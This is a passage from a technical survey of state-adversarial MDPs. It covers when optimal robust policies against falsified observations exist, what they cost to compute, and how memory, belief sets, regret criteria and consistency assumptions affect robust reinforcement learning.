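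The theorem also gives no measure of how much an agent loses when no optimal policy exists. If the adversary could confuse S1 with S2 but had to report S3 truthfully, there would again be no optimal policy. To get 100 at S2, the agent would have to take A1 whenever it observed S1 or S2, and it would then be stuck in S1 if it started there. But if it took A2 on both of these observations and A1 on S3, it would reach S3 within two steps from any start and stay there. Its worst-case values at S1, S2 and S3 would be 99.01, 99 and 100, each within 1 of the highest possible value at that state.

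The original example is much harsher because its adversary can make observations worthless. We can therefore learn little from it about how often no optimal policy exists when the perturbation sets are small, or how much that matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the usual definition of optimality is "probably not suitable" for SA-MDPs. They suggest that later work use a different definition or allow policies with memory. Changing the definition removes the conflict in the example, since p can be chosen to suit a given starting state.

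Theorem 4 concerns only stationary policies, so it doesn't imply that a policy with memory would be optimal. Zhang and colleagues (2021) say only that a stationary optimal policy "need not exist" and that history can be useful. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove that no history-dependent policy is best at every state of the three-state example either.

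Some later papers overstate the theorem. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, use SA-MDPs to model multi-message attacks on language models. They summarize the 2020 results as showing that optimal policies "must be history-dependent or randomized". This is wrong for the example in which the adversary can confuse only S2 and S3, where a policy with neither memory nor randomness is optimal. The original example has no optimal policy, with or without memory, so the statement does not apply to it.

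A stationary policy can guarantee a good result without being the best at every state. In the original example, the stationary policy with p = 0.9 guarantees at least 60 from any starting state, whatever the adversary does. So the lack of a stationary policy that is best everywhere doesn't imply that fixed safeguards can't guarantee robustness against false observations.

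## Optimality for a given starting distribution, and its computational cost

The three-state example has no optimal robust policy because a policy that helps an agent starting in S1 hurts one starting in S2 or S3. If the probability of each start is known, averaging settles the trade-off. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s. The score of a policy π is its average worst-case value,

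J(π) = Σ μ(s) · Ṽπ(s),

and a policy is best for μ if no stationary policy has a higher score. Han and colleagues call this score the "worst-case expected state value" and propose it as a replacement for optimality at every state.

### Why a best policy exists

In a finite SA-MDP, some stationary policy always has the highest score. The proof has four steps:

1. A stationary policy is a list of probabilities, one for each observation and action. Each lies between 0 and 1, and those for the same observation add up to 1. The set of all such lists is therefore closed and bounded, which makes it compact.
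2. There are only finitely many deterministic adversaries (27 in the three-state example), and one of them does the most harm from every start. So J(π) is the smallest of finitely many averages Σ μ(s) · Vπ∘ν(s), one for each adversary ν.
3. For a fixed ν, the values Vπ∘ν(s) solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend continuously on the policy's probabilities. Because γ is less than 1, the system always has exactly one solution, which also changes continuously.
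4. The minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum.

The same argument shows that the worst-case value at any single state has a maximum. It doesn't give an optimal robust policy, because different states may reach their maxima under different policies.

If an optimal robust policy exists and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, maximizing the new criterion yields an optimal robust policy. Any policy with a lower value than the optimal robust policy at some state would have a lower average value.

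### The start decides the policy

In the three-state example, it is enough to consider policies that ignore the observation and take A1 with probability p. For an agent that starts in S1, the best p is about 0.90, which gives a score of 60.7. If all three starts are equally likely, the score is 100(1 + p)/3, so the best choice is p = 1, with a score of 66.7. An agent with this policy earns nothing if it starts in S1, but its average score over the three starts is still higher than the 63.3 it would get with p = 0.9.

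If the agent starts in S1 with probability 0.4 and in each of the other two states with probability 0.3, the best p is about 0.97, and the value at S1 is 56, close to its maximum. If all three states are equally likely, the best policy instead gives up value at S1.

The two-agent game described earlier is even more sensitive to the starting distribution. If the agents start in the second state with probability 0.51, they should always choose different actions, which is worth 0 from the first state and 100 from the second. If the probability is 0.49, they should always choose the same action, which is worth 50.25 from the first state and 49.75 from the second. In both cases, the better policy is worth only about 1 more than the other on average.

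Someone who doesn't trust the starting probabilities can instead maximize the lowest worst-case value across all states. The existence proof still works because this objective only adds a minimum over finitely many states. In the three-state example, the solution is again p ≈ 0.90, which guarantees a value of at least 60.7 from every starting state.

### Why a Bellman recursion fails

The Bellman optimality equation relies on optimal substructure, which means that the best policy from today's state contains the best policy from tomorrow's.

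This property fails here. Suppose the agent starts in S1 and uses p = 0.9. When it reaches S2, its expected future reward is 65.9, although always taking A1 from then on would earn 100. The agent can't switch to that policy because it doesn't know it has reached S2. (An agent with memory could count its steps, taking A2 once and then always A1.) A recursion would still use 100 as the value of S2 when computing the value of S1.

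Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use a recursion anyway and aim for an approximate solution. Their agent considers every state that could have produced its observation and picks the action whose lowest action-value among these states is highest. This can be too cautious, because the true state and the worst-case state are each within ε of the observation and so can be 2ε apart. The rule is also deterministic. In the three-state example, every observation leaves all three states possible, so the agent would always take the same action (if it breaks ties consistently). From S1 this earns at most 33.7, compared with 60.7 for the best stochastic policy.

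### Several agents

Han and colleagues developed the starting-distribution criterion for teams of agents. Since a team may have no policy that is best at every state, they first asked whether it at least has a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can raise the team's value at any state, and no adversary can lower it, by changing only its own policy.

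Han and colleagues state that an equilibrium that holds at every state doesn't always exist, and offer a variant of the two-state game as proof. The agents earn 1 and stay where they are if they choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second. Otherwise they earn nothing and move to the other state. The adversaries can show the agents either state at any time. Han and colleagues argue that such an equilibrium would require the agents to always match in the first state and differ in the second, which the adversaries can prevent.

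But this game does have an equilibrium. If both agents toss fair coins, their actions match half the time, and neither agent can change this alone. The adversaries can't change it either, because the agents ignore what they see. The value is 50 at both states.

The theorem is still true and follows from the three-state example. Suppose the example's one agent and one adversary were in equilibrium at every state. Then the adversary would be the strongest against the agent's policy, and no other agent policy would do better against that adversary. The agent's policy would therefore be an optimal robust policy, but the example has none. Adding agents whose actions have no effect extends the result to teams of any size.

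Averaging over starting states also avoids the conflict for teams. Han and colleagues prove that every finite game has a team policy that maximizes the worst-case expected state value. Their proof resembles the one above, but they allow adversaries to choose at random, so there are infinitely many possible adversary policies. They therefore first show that the discounted sum of rewards is jointly continuous in the agents' and adversaries' policies.

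To search for such a policy, they train agents and adversaries at the same time, adjusting the agents in small steps to raise the score and the adversaries in small steps to lower it. In one test, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Under the trained adversaries, the team scored −401, while the best of three other methods, trained and tested under the same adversaries, scored −516. With true observations, the other methods scored between −382 and −391. This training can settle on a policy that is only better than similar ones, so it isn't guaranteed to find the policy that the theorem proves exists.

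### Committing to a policy first

Maximizing J is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. Here the agent leads by fixing its policy, and the adversary responds with the most harmful observations. This order is realistic for a trained agent, whose policy stays fixed while attackers study it.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent should prepare for the strongest attack against its policy, even if it thinks it knows the attacker's method, because the attacker could lie about that method. Suppose the adversary in the three-state example announces that it will show S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. The agent's best reply is to take A2 when it observes S2 and A1 when it observes S1, which would earn 100 from every starting state. But if the adversary instead shows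 S1 when the true state is S1, and S2 when the true state is S2 or S3, the agent earns nothing.

The term "Stackelberg equilibrium" has two meanings in this literature. Sun and Zheng require the leader's policy to be best from every starting state, which makes it an optimal robust policy, so such an equilibrium may not exist. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* requires the policy to be best only for a given starting distribution. The proof above shows that this second kind of equilibrium exists for stationary policies.

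Existence is harder to establish if the leader learns about the state from the follower's actions. In *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021) study a defender who commits first and sees the state only partially, and an attacker who sees it fully. Both players' actions become public after each stage. Zheng et al. prove that an equilibrium exists for a single stage, and they compute it by linear programming. For longer games with a fixed number of stages, they prove only that an approximate equilibrium exists. In these games, an attacker who uses its private knowledge also reveals some of it, so it may give up reward now to keep the defender uncertain. A stationary agent in an SA-MDP doesn't cause this problem, because it forgets each observation after acting.

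### Why the best policy is hard to compute

An adversary can compute its best reply to a given policy in polynomial time. However, according to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, finding a defense within any fixed margin ε of the best is NP-hard if attackers can falsify observations, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. This result applies even if the agent and the attacker are both limited to Markovian policies, which ignore the past.

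The proof shows that an algorithm for SA-MDPs would also solve POMDPs, which were already known to be hard:

1. Take a POMDP in which each state s always produces the same observation o(s). Any POMDP can be rewritten in this form with only a polynomial increase in size.
2. Keep its states, actions, transitions and rewards, and use some of the states as names for the observations.
3. Let B(s) contain only o(s).

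The adversary must now always show o(s), so the best defense within a class of policies is the best POMDP policy in that class.

The strength of the cited hardness results depends on the class of policies. For deterministic Markovian policies, the paper cites a 2001 result that even approximating the best one is NP-hard. Maximizing J can require random stationary policies, as in the three-state example, and for these the paper cites a 2012 result that covers only finding the exact optimum. That result rules out an efficient exact method unless P = NP, but leaves open whether an efficient approximation exists.

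The adversary in this proof often can't show the agent the true state, because B(s) may not contain s. Most work on SA-MDPs assumes that it does. The proof still works under this assumption if B(s) is changed to contain all the states that produce the same observation as s in the POMDP. The adversary can then always show one fixed member of each group of such states, so the agent can't do better than in the POMDP. The agent can do equally well by treating all members of a group alike, because the adversary's choice of member then has no effect. The problem is therefore hard because the agent can't tell some states apart, even if the adversary follows a simple fixed rule.

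### Cases with an efficient solution

The same paper considers attackers that change the true state, the agent's actions or its rewards, but not its observations. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker only wants to minimize the agent's reward, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an optimal stationary defense. Both players know the state and take turns, so the agent can choose its action separately at each state and a recursion works again. If the attacker can alter rewards, the result also requires that there be finitely many possible rewards.

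The algorithm can handle an attacker with its own goals if the process ends after a fixed number of steps. It starts from the last step and works backward. At each state, it tries every action the agent could take, computes the attacker's best reply to each, and keeps the action that leaves the agent with the most reward. The agent gains nothing by randomizing, because the attacker sees its action before replying.

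The paper tests this on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava. The agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and −20 each time it enters lava. An attacker can interfere only in two regions, near the other two corners. Without an attack, the ordinary optimal policy earns 3. False observations reduce this to −100 and altered actions to −160. With the defense, the agent takes a route between the two regions and still earns 3.

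This route never enters a region where attacks are possible, so it is safe from false observations too. Not every case is therefore hard, even though the general problem is. The solution also depends on where the agent starts, because an agent that began inside one of the two regions would not have the same guarantee.

### Minimizing regret

Another criterion measures how much an attack costs. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, propose it because they consider maximizing the worst-case value too cautious. They define the regret of a policy π under an adversary ν as

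Vπ(z) − Vπ,ν(z),

where z is the first observation. The first term is the value if z is the true state, and the second is the value if ν is choosing the observations. They then look for the policy whose largest regret over all adversaries is smallest.

This version of regret compares a policy's return under attack with the same policy's return without one, whereas regret in decision theory usually compares a choice with the best alternative. A bad policy can therefore have zero regret. In the three-state example, an agent that starts in S1 and always takes A1 earns no reward with or without an attack. If its first observation is S1, its largest regret is 0, which is the lowest possible, so the policy with p = 0.9 does no better by this measure.

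Minimizing the largest regret also lacks optimal substructure. Belaire and colleagues therefore replace it with a quantity that they call cumulative contradictory expected regret. At each step, it adds the gap between the reward for the chosen action at the observed state and the lowest reward for the same action at any nearby state:

c(z, a) = R(z, a) − min over s near z of R(s, a).

The substitute problem discounts later gaps and computes the next state as if the observation had been true. It is an ordinary MDP with gaps to minimize instead of rewards to maximize, so a recursion finds a policy that minimizes the discounted total from every state. That policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for the substitute problem, which ignores any harm from ending up in a worse state, and the guarantee implies no bound on the worst-case value.

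In the three-state example, the substitute leads to the worst possible policy. Each action earns 1 in some states and 0 in others, so the lowest reward nearby is always 0 and the cost of an action equals its reward. To minimize the total cost, the agent must always take an action that earns 0 in its current state, so it earns nothing even when its observations are true.

Belaire and colleagues recognize that their method can be too conservative. In one version, they train another network to choose at each step between the action with the highest value and the one with the lowest regret. This heuristic has no guarantee. In a highway driving simulation, this version scored 24.9 without an attack and 22.7 against an adversary trained to minimize its score. RADIAL, a method that trains agents not to change their actions under small perturbations, fell from 28.6 to 2.4. But on Pong, the regret-based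 agent scored 14.0 under attack, while WocaR, which trains on an estimate of the worst-case value, scored 18.7. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to Pong's sparse rewards, since the substitute does not distinguish between states with the same immediate reward.

Another highway test shows why how often attacks change an agent's action is a poor measure of its safety. Only 5% of attempted attacks changed RADIAL's action, but its score fell from about 22 to 4.2. Attacks changed the action of a third version of the regret method, which trains against several levels of adversary, in 60% of attempts, but it still scored 20.1.

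*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) defines the error in terms of the agent's beliefs about the true state, whereas the earlier method relied on the observed state alone. Its agents train on a cumulative substitute for the error.

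## Policies that use past observations

An agent that remembers its observations and actions can rule out true states that a single observation leaves open. Suppose a car drives along a street of numbered blocks, and the adversary can report any block within one of the true one. If the car reads 5, it is on block 4, 5 or 6. After it drives one block east, it must be on 5, 6 or 7. A second reading of 5 then rules out block 7, while a reading of 4 would leave only block 5. A stationary policy has to respond to both readings of 5 the same way.

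The adversary has to report 6 to keep the car as uncertain as it was. Memory therefore helps most when the false readings don't fit the car's movements.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues held the adversary fixed on the small grid where false readings had driven the agent into a trap, and solved the resulting POMDP. The solution needs only eight memory states and earns almost the full reward, but it is tailored to that adversary and has no guarantee against others. They also trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information from step to step, against learned adversaries. On the simulated robot Ant, such a network scored 716 under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 33 for a memoryless network trained the same way.

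### Memory in the three-state example

In the three-state example, the agent should leave S1 (action A2) and stay in S2 or S3 (action A1), but the adversary can show it any state. The benefit of remembering past observations depends on whether the agent sees its rewards.

If the agent can use past rewards, it can take A1 first and look at the reward. A reward of 1 means that it is in S2 or S3, so it keeps taking A1. A reward of 0 means that it is in S1, so it takes A2 once and A1 from then on. The adversary can't interfere, because the agent ignores the observed state. The agent loses reward only on the first step from S1, so its worst-case values are 99 at S1 and 100 at S2 and S3. No stationary policy guarantees more than 60.7 at S1.

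Even this policy is not best at every state. A value of 100 means a reward of 1 at every step. The agent can achieve this from S1 by taking A2 once and then always A1, and from S2 by always taking A1. A policy must therefore be certain to take A2 first to have a value of 100 at S1, and A1 first to have a value of 100 at S2. But the adversary can show the same state at the start in both cases, when the agent has no history to tell them apart. So no policy, with or without memory, has a value of 100 at both states.

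Kaplowitz and colleagues prove the same result for an agent that never sees its rewards, which faces a much harsher trade-off. Suppose a policy has value 100 at S3 and more than 0 at S1. If the agent starts in S1 and the adversary tells the truth, it must at some point take A2 with positive probability, or it would earn nothing. Until then it has seen only S1 and taken only A1. An adversary can produce the same history from S3 by showing S1 at every step. The agent then takes A2 with positive probability in S3, which earns nothing there, so the policy's value at S3 is below 100, contradicting the assumption. Without rewards, then, an agent that guarantees 100 at S3 gets 0 at S1. With rewards, guaranteeing 100 at both S2 and S3 lowers its value at S1 by only 1.

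An agent that sees no rewards can still use memory to count its own actions. Consider three plans: always take A1, take A2 once and then always A1, or take A2 twice and then always A1. Each plan has a value of 0 from a different starting state and at least 99 from the other two. Picking one of the plans at random, with equal probability, has a value of 66.3 from every start. This is close to the best possible value. If the three starts are equally likely and the adversary always shows S1, the true state remains equally likely to be any of the three, so the agent can expect at most 2/3 per step, or 66.7 in total.

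| Policy | Sees rewards | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, A1 with probability 0.9 | no | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| One of three plans at random | no | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| A1 first, then adapt to the rewards | yes | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| A2 first, then adapt to the rewards | yes | 100 | 99 | 98.0 |

### Equilibria for a given start

Since remembering past observations doesn't guarantee a policy that is best from every starting state, Kaplowitz and colleagues fix the starting distribution and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing only its own policy. In their game, the agent remembers all its observations and actions but doesn't see its rewards. The adversary also remembers everything it has seen, including the true states.

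An equilibrium exists for every starting distribution, and the agent's equilibrium policies are exactly the history-dependent policies with the highest worst-case value for that distribution. The proof starts with a game of finitely many steps. Each player then has finitely many complete plans, and the expected reward is linear in the probabilities that each player assigns to its plans, so von Neumann's minimax theorem provides an equilibrium. By a theorem of Kuhn's, a player who remembers everything can make separate random choices along the way instead of drawing a whole plan at the start. The proof then extends the result to the infinite game by taking the limit of equilibria for longer and longer games, which works because discounting makes late rewards negligible.

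This argument fails for a stationary agent, which can't remember which plan it drew. The order in which the agent and adversary commit to their policies can matter when those policies are stationary, but it doesn't matter when both have full memory.

An equilibrium policy is still weaker than an optimal robust policy, because it has to be best for only one starting distribution. An optimal robust policy would have to be an equilibrium policy for every starting distribution at once. In the three-state example, the equilibrium policy for a start in S1 takes A2 once and then A1, while the one for a start in S2 always takes A1.

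The strongest attack on a fixed policy can be deterministic, but an adversary in equilibrium may have to randomize, because the agent could otherwise learn to infer the true state from the adversary's reports.

### When the adversary has a memory too

Kaplowitz and colleagues built a small game to measure the effect of memory. The agent first chooses route A, which leads to state Y or Z with equal probability, or route B, which leads to X or Y. The adversary then reports a state. It can report X as X or Y, Y as Y or Z, and Z as Z or X. Finally, the agent can bet on Y, which pays 2 if the state is Y and −2 otherwise, or pass, which pays −1 in Y and 0 elsewhere. (A third option is never better than passing.)

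An adversary that remembers the route can make its reports uninformative by always reporting Z after route A and Y after route B. The agent then does best to bet blindly, which earns 0 on average. A memoryless adversary must treat Y the same way after both routes. If it always reports Y as Z, it hides the state after route A but reveals it after route B. It does best to report Y truthfully half the time, and an agent that knows this can earn 0.25.

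Kaplowitz and colleagues conclude that the agent is worse off when both sides have memory, with a value of 0 instead of 0.25. But 0.25 is the lowest limit that a memoryless adversary can impose on the agent, and no stationary policy can guarantee it. Under the stationary policy they list as the agent's half of the equilibrium, the agent takes route A, bets when it sees Y and passes when it sees Z. A memoryless adversary can report Z in both states, so that the agent always passes and earns −0.5 on average. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium. The best guarantee for a stationary policy is 0, the same as with memory, since the strongest adversary against a stationary policy needs no memory. The example does show that people who tune a defense to memoryless attackers can overestimate its safety.

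### Computing an equilibrium

To compute equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a type of game for which Horák and colleagues published an algorithm in 2023. In these games only one player sees the state, and both players move at the same time. Since the players in an SA-MDP take turns, the conversion splits each step in two. In the first half the adversary picks the observation and the agent has only a dummy move. In the second half the agent picks the action and the adversary has the dummy move. Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, and dividing the rewards by √γ makes the totals match those of the original SA-MDP.

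The algorithm works with belief states, as in a POMDP:

1. For every belief, keep a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game.
2. Starting from the initial belief, follow the branches of play where the bounds are still too far apart.
3. At each belief on the way, solve the game for that one step by linear programming and tighten both bounds.
4. Stop when the bounds at the initial belief differ by at most ε.

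The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing its policy. While computing it, the algorithm updates beliefs using observation probabilities from the adversary's current strategy, but the final policy depends only on the agent's own observations and actions, so its guarantee holds whatever the real adversary does.

Solving time grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps. On random games with four actions, it averaged 0.08 seconds for four steps, 1.5 seconds for six and 52 seconds for eight. Solving the largest game, which had ten steps and 3.1 million states, took 2,200 seconds on one core of a laptop processor.

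Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved twelve decisions of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. In the standard version, a fixed sequence of moves was already optimal, so false observations could not harm the agent. They therefore started the game with equal probability in one of two situations whose screens the adversary could make look alike. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary and 0.817 when both sides had memory. An approximate calculation gave 0.759 when neither side had memory. Memory helped the agent more than the adversary here, but Kaplowitz and colleagues note that it could help the adversary more in other games.

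### Belief sets and pessimistic Q-learning

Sun and Zheng use memory in a cheaper way. Their agent keeps a belief set, which contains every true state that its history allows but assigns no probabilities. After each action and new observation, it updates the set M in two steps:

- **Propagate:** replace M with all states that the last action could have led to from some state in M.
- **Filter:** keep only the states for which the adversary could have shown the new observation.

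This is how the car narrowed down its block. If the agent knows the transitions and the perturbation sets, M always contains the true state, whatever the adversary does.

The agent then takes the action with the highest minimum action-value over the states in M. This maximin rule is less cautious than the version without memory, which takes the minimum over every state near the current observation.

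To learn the action-values, Sun and Zheng adapt Q-learning, a method that estimates Q* from experience. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) toward a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Their pessimistic version replaces the best next action with the one the agent would take under attack:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the maximin action for the observation that the adversary shows at s′.

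This update need not be a contraction. The ordinary target uses the same value to choose the action and to set the target. The pessimistic target chooses the action using the lowest value in the candidate set, but then uses the chosen action's value at the true state. A small change in the lowest values can therefore change the chosen action and cause a large jump in the target.

Sun and Zheng give an example with three states and three actions, in which every action leads to the second state and the adversary can show the agent any state. Under one estimate of the action-values, the three actions' lowest values across the states are 3, 2 and 1, so the agent takes the first action, whose value in the second state is 11. Under another estimate, the lowest values are −2, −1 and −3, so the agent takes the second action, whose value in the second state is 0. The two estimates differ by at most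 10 in any entry, but the new targets differ by 11γ, which is 10.89 for γ = 0.99, so repeated updates may never converge.

The neural-network version uses the maximin value as the target. If each state had a fixed candidate set, this update would be a contraction, for the same reason as in an ordinary MDP. But belief sets depend on history, and the action-value function doesn't take the belief set as input, so the target for a given state and action can vary with the path that led to that state.

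Sun and Zheng also bound the loss relative to Q* for a version without history, but the bound is too loose to be useful at high discount factors. For example, when γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most 1 per unit of distance, no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is 394, even if the transitions don't depend on the state.

For large problems, a recurrent network that generates 30 possible true states replaces the exact belief set, so the actual true state may not be among them. The method was tested on a continuous 10 × 10 map with a reward of 200 for finding gold. Under an attack that could move the reported position by 0.5, the full method scored 176. The maximin rule without history scored −71, and the recurrent network with an ordinary action rule scored 46. Each score is an average of only ten episodes, and results for the two weaker methods varied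 widely.

### Training or the action rule?

Sun and Zheng's method is pessimistic both in its training target and in its choice of actions at test time. The test-time search slows down every decision, so it would be convenient if training alone made an agent robust. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) examined the training target and the test-time rule separately. Their comparison method, PB-GT, uses the maximin rule to collect training data under attack, but learns from the ordinary target and acts greedily at test time. They tested the action-values from each method under both the maximin and greedy rules.

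The main experiment used a 5 × 5 grid on which the adversary could report the true cell or an adjacent one. The reward was −1 for each step, +10 for a gold cell and −10 for a bomb cell, and episodes ended after at most 1,000 steps. For each of 500 random seeds, the agent trained for 2,000 episodes with ordinary Q-learning, then 500 with pessimistic Q-learning or PB-GT. Venkatesh and colleagues also trained 21 attackers, six of which had access to the agent's belief set. The table gives average returns. "Own attackers" are the three trained against that combination, which have access to the belief set if the agent uses one. The last column uses each seed's worst result across all 21 attackers and the no-attack case.

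| Training | Action rule | No attack | Own attackers | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |

The action rule provided most of the protection. With pessimistic action-values, switching from greedy to maximin actions improved the worst result on 89.6% of seeds. When both used the maximin rule, pessimistic training had a better worst result than PB-GT on 65.4% of seeds. PB-GT with greedy actions did little better than ordinary Q-learning, so training on attacked data alone was not enough.

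Attackers that saw the belief set were far more effective. The full pessimistic method averaged −159 against three attackers that did not see it and −435 against three that did. Sun and Zheng left attacks on the agent's beliefs as an open problem in 2024, so their earlier tests may have made the method look safer than it is.

However, all of these agents do badly under attack, and the two that use the maximin rule also do badly without an attack. About 70% of the full method's unattacked episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to belief sets that stay too large. After filtering, the sets contained an average of 3.6 cells when the readings were true and 2.5 under attack. As with the car, true readings are consistent with the agent's movements, so they rule out few possibilities.

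A much simpler policy with memory would beat every agent in the table under attack. The gold is on the top edge of the grid, one cell from the right-hand corner, and the bomb is directly below it on the bottom edge. Moves always succeed, and walls stop the agent. An agent that goes up four times, right four times and left once will reach the gold from any start in at most nine moves without touching the bomb, so it earns at least 2. No adversary can affect it because it ignores its observations. The maximin rule does not find such plans because it compares actions by their values in single states, and those values don't reflect whether an action makes the agent's position more certain.

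Belief sets worked better on a continuous version of the grid with smaller perturbations. Against an attacker that searched for the most harmful reading, the pessimistic agent averaged 2.0 over ten seeds, while ordinary Q-learning averaged −20.8. The maximin agent without history scored −26.0, so the maximin rule helped only when combined with memory. When Venkatesh and colleagues swapped the action rules on five of these seeds, PB-GT's action-values scored 1.9 with the maximin rule, and the pessimistic action-values scored 0.8. Pessimistic training therefore added no measurable benefit there.

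In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the maximin rule needed no special training. An ordinary network scored the maximum of 500 without an attack, but about 300 under random noise or a simple search attack. The same network with belief sets and the maximin rule scored 500 in all three cases. This method made each decision take about 34 times as long in CartPole, compared with 2.3 times on the continuous grid and 6.8 times on the 5 × 5 grid. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the maximin rule only when the belief set is large or the best actions have similar values, but they have not tested this.

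## Intrinsic state neighborhoods and the existence proof

Memory helps an agent work out which state it is in, but the agent doesn't need to know its state if the same action is best in every state it could be in. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a condition that guarantees an optimal robust policy exists.

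### States that share their optimal actions

Let A*(s) be the set of actions with the highest Q* in state s, where Q* belongs to the ordinary MDP without an adversary. The set contains several actions if they tie. The intrinsic state neighborhood of s consists of the allowed observations that have the same set of optimal actions as s:

B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : A*(s′) = A*(s) }.

For example, suppose a street has nine blocks and the depot is on block 5, where the run ends. The car should drive east on blocks 1 to 4 and west on blocks 6 to 9. The adversary can report any block within two of the true one. If the car is on block 2, the adversary can report blocks 1 to 4. East is the right direction on all of them, so the intrinsic neighborhood is the whole perturbation set. If the car is on block 4, the adversary can report blocks 2 to 6, but only 2, 3 and 4 are in the intrinsic neighborhood. Block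 5 is excluded because the run is over there and all actions tie, and block 6 is excluded because the car should drive west there.

The consistency assumption of the 2024 paper requires that B(s) = B*(s) at every state, meaning that no allowed perturbation may change the set of optimal actions. The street violates this assumption near the depot.

A year later, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the assumption with the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), an SA-MDP whose adversary can only show observations from B*(s). The ISA-MDP restricts the adversary instead of the environment, so it allows any street, including those with a depot in the middle, which the consistency assumption rules out. When the car is on block 4, the adversary may report only blocks 2, 3 and 4.

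A theorem about ISA-MDPs is also a theorem about SA-MDPs that satisfy the consistency assumption, although Li and colleagues call the ISA-MDP a more general description. If we shrink every perturbation set to its intrinsic neighborhood, the resulting SA-MDP satisfies the assumption, and any SA-MDP that satisfies the assumption is already an ISA-MDP.

In the street example, the ISA-MDP version gives a guarantee only against attackers that never report block 5 or 6 when the car is on block 4. An attacker that can shift the reading by two blocks has no reason to avoid those reports, since a false reading does the most harm there. Whether the guarantee is useful therefore depends on how often the consistency assumption holds for the perturbations attackers can actually make.

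### The proof

Under the consistency assumption, every Bellman-optimal policy is an optimal robust policy. The proof has two parts.

**An attack cannot lower the value of a Bellman-optimal policy.** Suppose the true state is s and the adversary shows ŝ. The policy takes an action from A*(ŝ). By the assumption, A*(ŝ) = A*(s), so this action is also optimal in s. This holds at every step, whatever the adversary shows, so the policy's value from any starting state s is the clean optimum V*(s).

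**No policy can have a higher worst-case value.** Take any policy, even a random one with memory, and any allowed adversary. Together they choose each action using the true states so far, earlier actions and chance, so they are equivalent to a single, possibly history-dependent policy for the ordinary MDP. V*(s) is the highest value any such policy can have, so the worst-case value can't exceed it.

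A Bellman-optimal policy thus reaches the upper limit at every state. At least one such policy is deterministic and stationary, so the SA-MDP has an optimal robust policy of this kind, and memory or randomness can't improve on it.

The first part of the proof doesn't assume that the adversary is stationary or deterministic. An adversary that randomizes or remembers the past is still limited to observations with the right optimal actions, so it can't do any harm either.

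This argument also covers more policies than the published proof. Li and colleagues (2025) state the theorem for all policies, including non-stationary ones, but in their appendix they compare the Bellman-optimal policy only with stationary policies.

Under the assumption, an agent can become robust without losing any performance on true observations, unlike in the three-state example. Finding a nearly optimal defense is NP-hard in general, but under the assumption the policy is easy to compute in a finite problem, because a standard planning algorithm can compute Q* without accounting for the adversary.

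The theorem requires the agent to act on the exact Q*, or at least to choose the same actions. A trained neural network only approximates Q*, and its errors can make the agent's action change where the action under Q* would stay the same. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* restates the existence theorem and leaves open whether training can reach the optimal robust policy in practice.

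### The consistent adversarial robust operator

Li and colleagues reach the theorem by a longer route. They look for an equation that plays the same role under attack as the Bellman optimality equation does without one. In the 2024 paper, they define the consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator, which turns an estimate Q into a new one:

(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over ŝ in B(s′) of Q(s′, g(ŝ)),

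where g(ŝ) is the action with the highest Q at ŝ. (They write an expectation in place of the sum, because their states are continuous.) When the process reaches s′, the adversary shows ŝ and the agent takes the action that looks best there. The formula then scores this action at the true state s′, and the adversary picks the observation with the lowest score.

The 2025 paper misprints the definition, with s′ in place of ŝ in the choice of action. Taken literally, the formula would mean that the agent sees the true state, and it would reduce to the Bellman optimality equation.

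Under the consistency assumption, Q* is a fixed point of the CAR operator. At each next state s′, every allowed observation leads the agent to an action that is optimal in s′. These actions all have the same value, the maximum of Q* at s′, so taking the minimum over observations has no effect. The fixed-point equation then reduces to the Bellman optimality equation, which Q* satisfies.

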